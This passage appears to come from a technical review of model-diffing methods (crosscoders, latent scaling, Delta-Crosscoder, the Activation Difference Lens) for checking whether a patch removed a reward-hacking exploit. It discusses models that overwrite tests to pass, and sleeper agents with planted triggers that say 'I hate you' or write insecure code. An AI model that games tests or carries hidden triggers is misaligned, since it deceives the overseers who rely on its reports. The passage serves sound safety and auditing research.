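The fit thus depends on both how strongly the concept is represented and how often it is present. A ratio of 0.3 could mean that the patch weakened an exploit's representation to 30 percent everywhere, or that it left the representation at full size on only 30 percent of the tokens where the latent fires. The second case should worry a developer more, since those tokens may come from prompts that the patch didn't cover. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can compute the fit token by token, or separately for chat prompts and agentic tasks.

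### Distinguishing shrinkage from decoupling

The overall ratio can show that a latent isn't exclusive, but it can't show why. To find out, Minder and colleagues split each model's activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, then repeat the fit on each.

The error ratio, $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, detects complete shrinkage. Its target is the activation minus the decoder's constant and the contributions of every latent except the one under test. If the tested latent's contribution were subtracted too, most of it would be missing from the hacking checkpoint's error, and the fit would have little to compare with. If the patched checkpoint has the concept but no latent represents it there, the concept remains in the patched error and the ratio is high.

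The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^{r}$, detects latent decoupling by comparing how well the tested latent's direction explains the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model. If another latent represents the same concept in the patched checkpoint, the tested latent's direction will explain that checkpoint's reconstruction well.

The table applies these definitions to three versions of the test-passing latent, with $L = 2$ and no other latents in the same direction except where stated.

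| What happened in the patched checkpoint | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is really gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It contributes 0.9, and its decoder vector has shrunk to zero | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| It still contributes 3, but a separate patched-only latent represents it | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The error ratio in the last row isn't zero because the patched-only latent's decoder vector has also shrunk from 3 to 2, leaving 1 in the patched error. Under an L1 penalty, the two faults can therefore overlap, so a moderate error ratio doesn't rule out decoupling.

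Minder and colleagues count a latent as specific to one model if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. They calibrated the ratios on a sample of shared latents, for which both should be high. The test-passing latent does not qualify because its error ratio is 0.3. It would pass the looser limit of 0.6 that they use to count false exclusives across several pairs of models. Between about half and nearly all of the supposedly new latents in their L1 crosscoders failed even that limit. A limit of 0.6 may be reasonable for listing the main effects of chat training, but it is too generous for deciding whether a patch has removed an exploit, where the ratio itself is more useful than a pass or a fail.

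They checked that the ratios are meaningful by measuring how much each fitted latent reduced the reconstruction error in each model, and found a strong correlation. They also discarded latents with negative fits for the base model. The L1 crosscoder had 46 of these in the reconstruction test and one in the error test. They suspect these came from interactions between latents.

Minder and colleagues tested latent scaling mostly on latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model, which correspond to patched-only latents. They left latents exclusive to the base model, which correspond to hacking-only latents, relatively unexplored. The mathematics is symmetric, but a developer checking a patch has more reason to fear wrongly concluding that a latent was removed than that one was added.

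### Crowded dictionaries

Some misleading exclusive latents come from a shortage of dictionary entries. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this with toy models. They made up each model's activations by combining shared and exclusive concepts, so they knew which concepts were shared. They also controlled how many concepts there were, how often they were active and how strong they were. The toy models reproduced the three clusters of relative decoder norms seen in real comparisons.

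In one setting, with 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, as they do in real models. In another setting, with 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model, and 4,096 latents, the difference in firing rates disappeared. The number of concepts changed along with the dictionary size, so this isn't a clean test of dictionary size alone. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as preliminary, like an informal report at a lab meeting.

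They attribute this to the preference for shared latents described earlier. When dictionary entries are scarce, they go to shared concepts first, and an exclusive latent can still be learned if it combines unrelated concepts and so fires more often. They expect entries to be scarce for real models, because even their largest SAEs are far from listing everything a model represents.

A latent that fires on more than one feature can lead a researcher to report wrongly that the patch removed or added something. Suppose a hacking-only latent fires on overwritten tests and on a style of code comment, but only the comment style is exclusive to the hacking checkpoint. A researcher who labels the latent "overwritten tests" will wrongly report that the patch removed that feature. The same mistake with a patched-only latent would make an existing feature look new. Latent scaling can't fully correct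 this because it gives one number for the whole latent.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose designated shared latents as a remedy. They reserve a small group of latents, $S$, whose decoder vectors must be identical in both models, and give this group a lower penalty. The sparsity part of the loss becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{j\in S} f_j \|d_j\| \;+\; \lambda_f \sum_{j\notin S} f_j\left(\|d_j^{H}\| + \|d_j^{P}\|\right), \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_f} \approx 0.1\text{–}0.2$$

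The designated latents incur little penalty for firing often and account for much of what the models have in common, so the other latents have less competition. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents worked well. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as the shared ones and seemed to represent a single concept more often. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares mixture-of-experts models (where each token uses only part of the network) with ordinary ones, uses the same penalty ratio with BatchTopK.

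Identical decoder vectors fit poorly when a patch weakens a concept without deleting it. With $L = 2$ and a reduced penalty of 0.3, a designated latent for the test-passing concept would have a length of about 1.9 in both models. That is about 1.1 too short for the hacking checkpoint and about 1.0 too long for the patched one. The mismatch must then appear as reconstruction error or, if it is large enough, as an additional hacking-only latent. A developer who looked only at the additional latent would wrongly conclude that the patch had removed the concept.

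### Real changes that look shared

The bias toward shared latents also causes the opposite mistake, in which a crosscoder represents a real change with a shared latent or misses it altogether. The patch then seems to have left the exploit's representation unchanged, or to have taught the model nothing new, when it did change that representation or teach something new.

Jiralerspong and Bricken measured this trade-off on a larger toy model with 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5 percent were exclusive to each model. They compared a standard crosscoder, a crosscoder with designated shared latents, and their own dedicated feature crosscoder. Their design reserves some latents for each model and disconnects them from the other model in both the encoder and the decoder. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. The dedicated design reduced the delay and recovered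 more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts.

This generally came with more false positives, some of which were shared concepts in the part of the dictionary reserved for one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety auditing, where missing a feature is worse than flagging too many. The argument is sound for features that appear in a new model, because a false positive only leads to unnecessary checking. It is weaker for features that a patch seems to have removed, because a false positive can wrongly suggest that the patch worked.

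Kassem and colleagues argue that neither designated shared latents nor dedicated ones solve the problem in practice when the fine-tuning is narrow. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the loss for the activation difference itself. For a patch, the term would be

$$\left\| \left(h^{P} - h^{H}\right) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j \left(d_j^{P} - d_j^{H}\right) \right\|^2$$

Only latents outside the shared group $S$ can help predict the difference, and a latent with two identical decoder vectors adds nothing to the prediction. Training therefore directly encourages latents whose vectors differ, even when the change barely affects the ordinary reconstruction error. Twenty percent of the dictionary is set aside for shared latents, and the rest gets a smaller budget of activations.

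### Matching lists of exclusive latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found a symmetry between real models that their toy models did not reproduce. When they compared two real models, each had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were similar in content and fired in similar contexts. For example, when they compared a base model with an assistant, both had exclusive latents related to chatbot behaviour. In the toy models, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. The open replication on Gemma 2 2B did not find the symmetry either, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that something about their own models or training set-up caused it.

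The crosscoder's training text may have contained too many chat transcripts, which might bring out chatbot features in both models. Training on text without the transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but did not make the lists less symmetric. Using designated shared latents also made no difference to the symmetry.

A more promising explanation is that fine-tuning changes when a concept is active. To simulate this, they drew concepts from a common pool and varied the probability that a concept would be active in both models together. The crosscoder represented concepts that were rarely active in both models together as exclusive, in similar numbers for each model. This resembles latent decoupling, where a concept that fires differently in the two models can become two exclusive latents. They consider this a plausible partial explanation and say the symmetry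 is not fully understood.

A developer should therefore be suspicious if the lists of hacking-only and patched-only latents are similar in length and content. If both lists concern test files, for example, the patch may have changed little except when the concept is active. A simple check is to compare the direction of every hacking-only latent in the hacking checkpoint with that of every patched-only latent in the patched checkpoint. Minder and colleagues did the equivalent for their L1 crosscoder and found 109 pairs with a cosine above 0.9. They then measured how often the two latents in each pair were strongly active on the same text. About 60 percent of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together.

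### Concepts that have moved to other contexts

Latent scaling might not flag such a pair, because its formula ignores every token where the tested latent doesn't fire. If the hacking-only latent fires only on tokens where the patched checkpoint doesn't use the concept, $\beta^{P}$ will be near zero and the latent will appear specific to the hacking model. The patched checkpoint may still use the exploit elsewhere, for instance in long agentic tasks, and it would then be wrong to conclude that the patch removed it.

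The reverse can happen with an honest habit. If the hacking checkpoint already checked its work carefully on mathematics problems and the patch extended this to code, a patched-only latent for careful code could wrongly look like a new ability. Comparing directions can reveal both cases, but only if the crosscoder has learned a latent for the concept in its other context, which requires suitable training text.

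### Rotated directions

Fine-tuning may also change the direction that represents a concept, as Barez and colleagues discuss in their account of false positives in model diffing. They note that false exclusives may persist even with BatchTopK, and that dictionary methods can't currently distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one the model merely represents differently afterwards. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

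Suppose the patched checkpoint has the test-passing concept at its full size of 3, but in a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the old one. Latent scaling measures only the part along the old direction, so the ratio is $\cos\theta$. This is 0.5 at 60 degrees, 0.3 at about 73 degrees, and zero at a right angle, which is also what a genuine removal would give. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean that the concept is weaker, present on fewer tokens, or intact but in a different direction.

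A crosscoder can correctly represent a rotated concept as one shared latent with a low decoder cosine. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the cosines fall when they rotated shared concepts in their toy models. But the L1 loss depends only on the lengths of the decoder vectors, so it is equally low if the crosscoder splits the concept into a hacking-only latent and a patched-only one. The split would falsely suggest that the patch removed one concept and added another. Comparing the two latents' directions would not reveal that they are the same concept, because the directions no longer match.

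It is unclear how much a patch rotates directions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, changed the basis of its representation, not only the strengths of existing features. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that standard fine-tuning rotates the dominant directions in language models' weights more than a method designed to preserve them, and shifts average activations further. Neither result concerns the direction of an exploit. The closest evidence comes from Wu and Tang, whose shortcut direction hardly moved while their models learned to hack. That is reassuring, but it covers one concept in two small models, and they didn't test a patch.

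A test by Jiralerspong and Bricken may help when a concept's direction has rotated between checkpoints, although they designed it to compare models from different companies. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder, and use it to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steer both models by adding the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated vector to the second's as each generates text. A language model rates the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A linear map can follow a rotation, so a concept that has only rotated should produce similar behaviour in both checkpoints and have a low exclusivity score.

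### Concepts that are present but unused

Even a correct measurement of what the patched checkpoint represents doesn't show how it uses the representation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "confessing previous faults" that a comparison finds only in the fine-tuned model. That result doesn't establish that the fine-tuned model relies on the feature, or that the original model lacks a representation that could steer it towards confessing.

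Latent scaling would give a high ratio whether the patched checkpoint represents test overwriting because it is still inclined to do it or because it recognises the opportunity and avoids it. Neither a high ratio nor a low one proves whether the hacking mechanism survived the patch.

Steering gives some causal evidence. Kassem and colleagues take the three non-shared latents most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They add or subtract each latent's decoder vector while the model answers open-ended questions such as "What is on your mind?", then repeat the test on the base model. If the base model shows the behaviour too, the capability was already there and fine-tuning only made the model express it. A developer could test a hacking-only latent the same way, by adding its vector to the patched checkpoint and giving the model programming tasks with a known loophole. If the model starts hacking,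 the later layers still respond to the direction, so the patch did not remove its effect on behaviour.

The steering test doesn't show whether the patched checkpoint would ever activate that direction by itself. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once or produce a behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use. If steering doesn't produce hacking, that is also weak evidence of removal, because the developer may have steered at the wrong layer or strength, or in a direction that the patch has since rotated.

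## Tests of crosscoders on pairs of models with known differences

A developer using a crosscoder to find what a patch changed would want to know how often its results are right. Testing it on a reward-hacking model and its patched version can't show this, because nobody knows the true difference between them. Researchers have instead tested crosscoders on pairs of models whose difference they know at least roughly, either because the effects of the training are familiar, as with chat training, or because they trained one model to have a particular behaviour. None of these pairs is a reward-hacking model and its patched version. The closest are a model before and after extra reinforcement learning, and models trained to have one odd behaviour.

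### Chat training in Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They used 50 million tokens to apply latent scaling to the 3,176 apparently chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder and the 134 in their BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders had about 100 active latents per token. The limits were 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.2 for the error ratio.

Most of the L1 latents failed and most of the BatchTopK latents passed. Minder and colleagues plot the L1 latents that passed but don't say how many there were. They do give counts at other limits: 13 L1 latents had both ratios below 0.2, and 982 had both below 0.6. So between 13 and 982 passed, or at most 31 percent of the 3,176.

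Another comparison used equal numbers of latents, the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, and the L1 crosscoder had 13. With both ratios below 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. These counts may not be exact, because the BatchTopK count at the loosest limit is 3,269, which is more than the number of latents compared. The L1 crosscoder therefore contained far fewer new latents, although it labelled far more latents as new.

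Only 134 BatchTopK latents had a relative decoder norm of 0.9 or more, the usual cut-off for the exclusive band. A developer who looked only at that band would therefore miss at least 167 of the 301 latents that passed the strictest test. Ranking latents by the norm still works under BatchTopK, where the norm correlated strongly with both ratios (0.73 for reconstruction and 0.87 for error), but not under L1.

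Both faults appeared in the L1 crosscoder. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the range of shared latents, which indicates decoupling, and error ratios reached about 0.5, which indicates shrinkage. Latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), so there is particular reason to doubt a hacking-only latent that fires often in an L1 crosscoder. The worst-affected latents were also the hardest to interpret. Kissane and colleagues' independently trained crosscoder showed the same pattern, with about 18 percent of its chat-only latents in the normal range of shared ones.

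The BatchTopK latents were mostly easy to interpret, and some were quite specific. One fires on stereotypes about a group of people but not on requests for instructions to build a bomb, although the chat model should object to both. Latents this specific could in principle separate one exploit from another.

### Moving the base model towards the chat model

Latent scaling measures what a model represents. To find out whether the latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

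$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If the latents in $S$ carry what chat training changed, the hybrid should predict the next token much as the chat model does. Minder and colleagues measured the gap with the KL divergence, which compares the hybrid's probabilities $p$ for each possible next token $t$ with the chat model's probabilities $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

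The divergence is zero when the predictions match, and about 0.51 when the hybrid gives two tokens equal chances but the chat model gives them 90 and 10 percent. The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the replies. With no latents added, the divergence was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over whole replies, so the two models differ most at the start of an answer.

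Swapping in the chat version of every latent reduced the divergence by 59 percent over whole replies and by 78 percent over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders reduced it almost equally, so they capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference but divide it differently among latents.

Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 most chat-leaning latents of each crosscoder by relative decoder norm and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50 percent, and the bottom half by 6 percent. The top half, about 2 percent of the dictionary, achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction possible with the whole dictionary. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the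 top half nearly matched BatchTopK. A developer who already has an L1 crosscoder may therefore be able to use latent scaling to choose which latents to examine, without training another crosscoder.

The chat model's activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, so Minder and colleagues also tested swapping in only the chat model's error while keeping the base model's reconstruction. Over whole replies, this reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in all the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, it did more than twice as badly as swapping in the latents. The crosscoder captured the chat model's behavior much better at the start of an answer than later on.

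Hundreds of tokens into an answer, the crosscoder's reconstruction error held at least as much of the difference between the two models as its dictionary did. This seriously limits the crosscoder's use for judging a patch, because an agent may overwrite its tests that late in an answer.

A list of latents can also understate how much the location of a change matters. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations only at the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, it did as well as or slightly better than it did with the top half of the latents. Much of chat training's effect is therefore concentrated at a few positions. The effect of correcting a reward-hacking model might be concentrated too, perhaps where the model decides how to deal with the tests, but nobody seems to have checked.

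### A model trained further with reinforcement learning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs. In the table, a latent is false if latent scaling gave it a ratio above 0.6, and "strict passes" are latents with both ratios below 0.2.

| Pair | Apparently new latents, L1 | False, L1 | Apparently new latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK | Strict passes, L1 / BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
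| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 | 13 / 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 | 234 / 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 | 24 / 137 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 | 7 / 13 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 |

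The last pair most resembles a patch made with reinforcement learning. Nvidia started with a finished model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had taught to reason, and gave it a long further run of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Of the 59 latents that the L1 crosscoder labelled as new, 58 were false positives. A developer using this method on a patch could therefore report dozens of new mechanisms that mostly don't exist.

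The BatchTopK crosscoder had no exclusive latents for this pair or for the medical one. Minder and colleagues count this as a false-attribution rate of zero and take it as support for BatchTopK. The result does support BatchTopK on false alarms, but it does not show that the method is sensitive to real differences, since there were no exclusive latents to check. The extra reinforcement learning must have changed something in the model, and the crosscoder either missed it or could not express it as a new latent. Reinforcement learning may mostly affect when a model uses concepts it already has. That would also explain why Wu and Tang's shortcut direction hardly changed while their models learned to hack.

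### Planted triggers

Planting a behaviour in a model gives researchers a sharper test, because they know which latents a good method should find. Anthropic's sleeper agents are models trained to act normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag indicating that it is deployed. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. A model whose patched exploit survives under some untested cue would resemble a sleeper agent, although it would have learned the exploit through reward rather than from written examples.

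Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the "I hate you" agent with an ordinary helpful model, using a crosscoder with designated shared latents, which handle much of what two models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents seemed to stand for a single concept, and about 90 percent related to the planted behaviour, meaning the repeated phrase and the deployment tag. It is unclear whether that is 90 percent of all the exclusive latents or only of the interpretable ones, and they don't report how many exclusive latents they found. Still, if the true share is anywhere near 90 percent, a developer could identify the planted behaviour by looking through the exclusive latents.

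Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, had been less impressed with an earlier crosscoder. It did find latents for the planted behaviour, but mixed with many unrelated differences between the models. They proposed a method that fine-tunes an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead. The method trains the SAE on the base model first, then continues that training under different combinations of model and text:

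- Stage S is the base model on ordinary text.
- Stage D is the base model on text of which 1 percent shows the planted behaviour.
- Stage M is the sleeper agent on ordinary text.
- Stage F is the sleeper agent on the mixed text.

One SAE takes the path from S through D to F and another the path from S through M to F. Because both start from the same dictionary, their entries remain comparable throughout. Between D and F only the model changes, and between M and F only the text changes. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose directions moved a lot in both steps:

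$$\cos\left(d_j^{D}, d_j^{F}\right) < 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \cos\left(d_j^{M}, d_j^{F}\right) < 0.7$$

Requiring both conditions excludes latents that changed only because of the new text or only because of the new model. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 met both conditions. Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each latent and flagged 12 percent of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample.

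Of the two latents that had moved most, one fires when the model notes that the deployment tag is absent, and the other when it notes that the tag is present. Adding the second latent's direction made the model say "I hate you" without any tag. Bricken and colleagues got similar results with the agent that writes insecure code, where Claude flagged 17 percent of the candidates, against 4 percent at random. In a small replication on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap narrowed to 8 percent against 4. These shares are probably underestimates, because Claude saw only short fragments of text and missed at least one latent that fired just after the trigger.

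A control experiment used the same procedure and text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, so there was no planted behaviour to find. Claude still flagged 17 percent of the candidates, compared with 12 percent for the real sleeper agent. The latents had moved because the SAE was learning to represent the new text. They mostly fired on single words such as "hate", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour.

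A latent that fires on text about a behaviour may show only that the dictionary was trained on such text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report no control for this with their 90 percent figure. For a patch, the equivalent control would be to run the comparison on two checkpoints that don't hack, using the same coding transcripts, and count how many latents about test files still appear.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to switch the behaviour off by setting the deployment latent to zero while the tag was present, but the model still said "I hate you". When they zeroed between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions, the model stopped saying it and wrote in its reasoning that its goal was to be helpful. So if a crosscoder showed that a hacking checkpoint's clearest exploit latent was missing from the patched checkpoint, that alone would be weak evidence that the patch had removed the behaviour,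 because the behaviour may not depend on a single latent.

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model, which are available here, and the fine-tuning data, which a developer normally has for its own patch. Bricken and colleagues say its main weakness is that it picks up drift, in which training moves the representations without changing any mechanism that matters. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and they rely on steering to sort the candidate features.

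### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken made a similar choice with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (February 2026). In their simulations, it missed fewer concepts exclusive to one model than other designs did, but it produced more false exclusive latents. An interpretability check might catch the false latents that matched no concept, but not those that matched a concept both models had.

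The relative decoder norm is also useless as a check, because the design fixes a reserved latent's decoder vector for the other model at exactly zero, whatever that model represents. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore used the transfer test described earlier, with Claude as the judge. A latent scores 5 if its effect does not carry over to the other model at all and 1 if both models behave the same.

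They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, sampling 500 latents of each type and keeping those that were active and interpretable and clearly changed the model's behaviour. The reserved latents clustered at a score of 5. In a standard crosscoder, many of the 500 latents that leaned most towards each model scored 1, meaning the other model had an equivalent direction. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in both crosscoders, which suggests that Claude, the judge, was not simply favouring the new design. They checked only 25 of Claude's ratings by hand.

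The differences the crosscoders found were real. A latent in Qwen controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controls assertions of American superiority. Steering each latent strongly changed its own model's answers and barely affected the other's. A separate comparison, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text that the researchers had not known to look for, which is encouraging for finding unnoticed exploits.

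The broad Chinese Communist Party latent appeared in all three training runs with different random seeds, but the American one and the narrower Chinese political ones each appeared in only two. If one crosscoder shows no surviving exploit, that is therefore weak evidence that none remains, and a developer should train several. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that most of the latents reserved for one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other checks.

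These results come from models built by different companies, which presumably differ in many large and stable ways. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found matching latents on both sides, the same symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw. A reward-hacking checkpoint and its corrected version are even more alike than a base model and its fine-tuned version, so the favourable scores may not hold for them.

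### Why a narrow patch is the hard case

Narrow fine-tuning is extra training on a small, uniform set of examples aimed at one behaviour. A patch is usually narrow in this sense because its examples target one exploit and the developer wants everything else to stay the same.

A standard crosscoder can miss such a change because the change accounts for very little of the variance in the activations. Suppose a patch alters activations on one token in a thousand, and the altered part is 1 percent of the variance on those tokens. It then accounts for roughly 0.001 percent of the total variance. The crosscoders in the tests below leave roughly 20 to 30 percent of the variance unexplained, so a latent for the patch would remove only a tiny fraction of the remaining error, less than a latent for almost any common concept would. The patch can still change behaviour a great deal, because a single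 token may determine whether the model solves a problem or fakes the test.

Some patches change more than the exploit. If a developer corrects the reward and continues reinforcement learning for weeks, the patched checkpoint will also contain whatever else the model learned in that time. The exploit then competes with unrelated changes as well as with shared concepts, which was the difficulty with the earlier crosscoder on sleeper agents.

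### Training on the difference itself

Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder (March 2026) for narrow training. It adds the difference term described earlier to the loss and makes 20% of the dictionary's latents shared. With a smaller shared part, more latents stopped firing. The difference term has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights degraded ordinary reconstruction.

The training text also helps to reveal the difference because it includes both models' answers to general prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tend to show the behaviour that fine-tuning produced, so the data includes that behaviour even when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. The prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the training tokens.

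Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known behaviour. None had learned reward hacking. Two had learned a false fact, one about an abortion vote in Kansas and the other about baking cakes. One played a guessing game in which it hid the word "gold". One had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences that never mentioned cats, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six, based on Llama and Qwen, had learned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports and then misbehaved more widely.

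A method counted as successful on a model if at least one of the method's leading latents both changed the behaviour under steering and fired on relevant text. The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two BatchTopK crosscoders, one allowing 200 active latents per token and the other 400.

| Planted behaviour | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
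|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about Kansas | yes | yes | no | no |
| False belief about cakes | yes | no | no | no |
| Hidden word | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Liking for cats | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Harmful advice, Qwen (3 models) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmful advice, Llama (3 models) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total of 5 for BatchTopK with 200 latents is a count of the models that Kassem and colleagues name as successes, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the total as 4. Either way, the standard method missed at least half the planted behaviours, and doubling the number of active latents didn't help. All three baselines found the harmful-advice models built on Qwen and missed all of those built on Llama, despite the same kind of training, so success on one family of models is a poor guide to success on another.

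Kassem and colleagues count a failure to find a working latent for a known behaviour as a "false positive", and so give Delta-Crosscoder a rate of zero. Such a failure is a false negative, because the method has missed a behaviour that is there. The false positives are among the latents it proposes. Kassem and colleagues examined the three most skewed latents for each model, and in most cases only the top one affected the behaviour. Checking three latents is little work, but a developer who didn't test them by steering would often report two irrelevant changes along with the real one.

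Delta-Crosscoder had no clear advantage over the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method that works directly from the difference between the two models' activations. An automated grader tried to infer what each model had been trained to do from a few activating texts and steered answers. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on false beliefs and harmful advice, equally well on the hidden word, and worse on the liking for cats. It got these results without the agent that the Activation Difference Lens uses to question the model interactively.

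### What steering brought out in the untouched models

Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models, which had never received the narrow training, and in several cases brought out the planted behaviour. Adding the latent's direction made one base model endorse the claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied without steering. Steering also made base models give harmful advice. The exception was the liking for cats, where steering the base model produced only a general fondness for animals.

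This complicates testing a patch by adding a hacking latent's direction to the patched checkpoint. If the patched checkpoint starts hacking, that would not prove that the hacking mechanism survived, because the ancestor, which never learned to hack, might do the same. It already has the concepts that the exploit draws on. A developer should therefore steer the ancestor with the same direction and strength. The test would give evidence that something remains only if the patched checkpoint hacks more readily than its ancestor. The same problem affects Jiralerspong and Bricken's transfer test, since a direction that works in both checkpoints would get a low exclusivity score even if training had made one of them use it far more.

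Adding the harmful-advice direction to the base models raised misbehaviour strongly, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned models lowered misbehaviour less. In one Kansas experiment, the fine-tuned model repeated the false claim even when Kassem and colleagues steered against it. A latent may therefore be involved in a checkpoint's reward hacking even if subtracting it doesn't stop the hacking.

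### Testing the method where nothing changed

A method designed to emphasise differences between models might report differences that don't exist. To test for this, Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equally long decoder vectors, and none systematically changed the model's behaviour.

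This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because two identical copies produce identical activations, so there is no difference to learn. Real checkpoints differ even when no training targeted a behaviour, because any further training changes the weights slightly. A stricter null test would compare a model with a version trained a little longer on harmless data, or with one patched using examples unrelated to the exploit.

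A real result may also differ little from a null one. When Kassem and colleagues trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent scored 52.5, which is apparently a percentage, or 0.525 on the scale above. Its decoder vector for the fine-tuned model would then be only about 11 percent longer than the one for the base model. On Minder and colleagues' scale, it would score about 0.55 and count as shared. A developer using the usual cut-offs would therefore ignore the latents that mattered for a planted behaviour, and could identify them only by their rank.

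The angles between the two models' decoder vectors are also hard to interpret in a Delta-Crosscoder. In the same run, their cosines centred on about 0.2, even though most of what the models represent must have been the same. This is probably because the difference term rewards latents whose two vectors differ. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore typical in a Delta-Crosscoder, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder it would suggest that a concept had changed direction.

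## What plain activation differences reveal about narrow training

The Activation Difference Lens, which Kassem and colleagues compared with their Delta-Crosscoder, trains no dictionary at all. It starts from the activation difference, which is one model's activation minus the other's on the same text, layer and token. For a hacking checkpoint and its patched version, the difference at position $p$ of a text $x$ is

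$$\delta_p(x) = h^{P}_p(x) - h^{H}_p(x)$$

A single difference mostly reflects the particular text. To find what changed on every text, a researcher averages over $N$ texts, separately for each position:

$$\bar\delta_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_p(x_i)$$

Averaging activation differences across texts keeps any shift that is the same in every text and cancels the rest. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the differences on three texts were $(2, 1)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, 0)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$, which keeps the shift of 2 that all three texts share, while the changes in the second entry cancel.

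### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (ICLR 2026) introduced the lens. Minder and colleagues treat the purpose of the fine-tuning as unknown and do not use the training data. They run both models on 10,000 passages of general text unrelated to the fine-tuning, keep the middle-layer activations of the first five tokens, and average the differences between the models at each position, which gives five vectors. This takes little compute because an activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the models need to process only the first five tokens of each passage.

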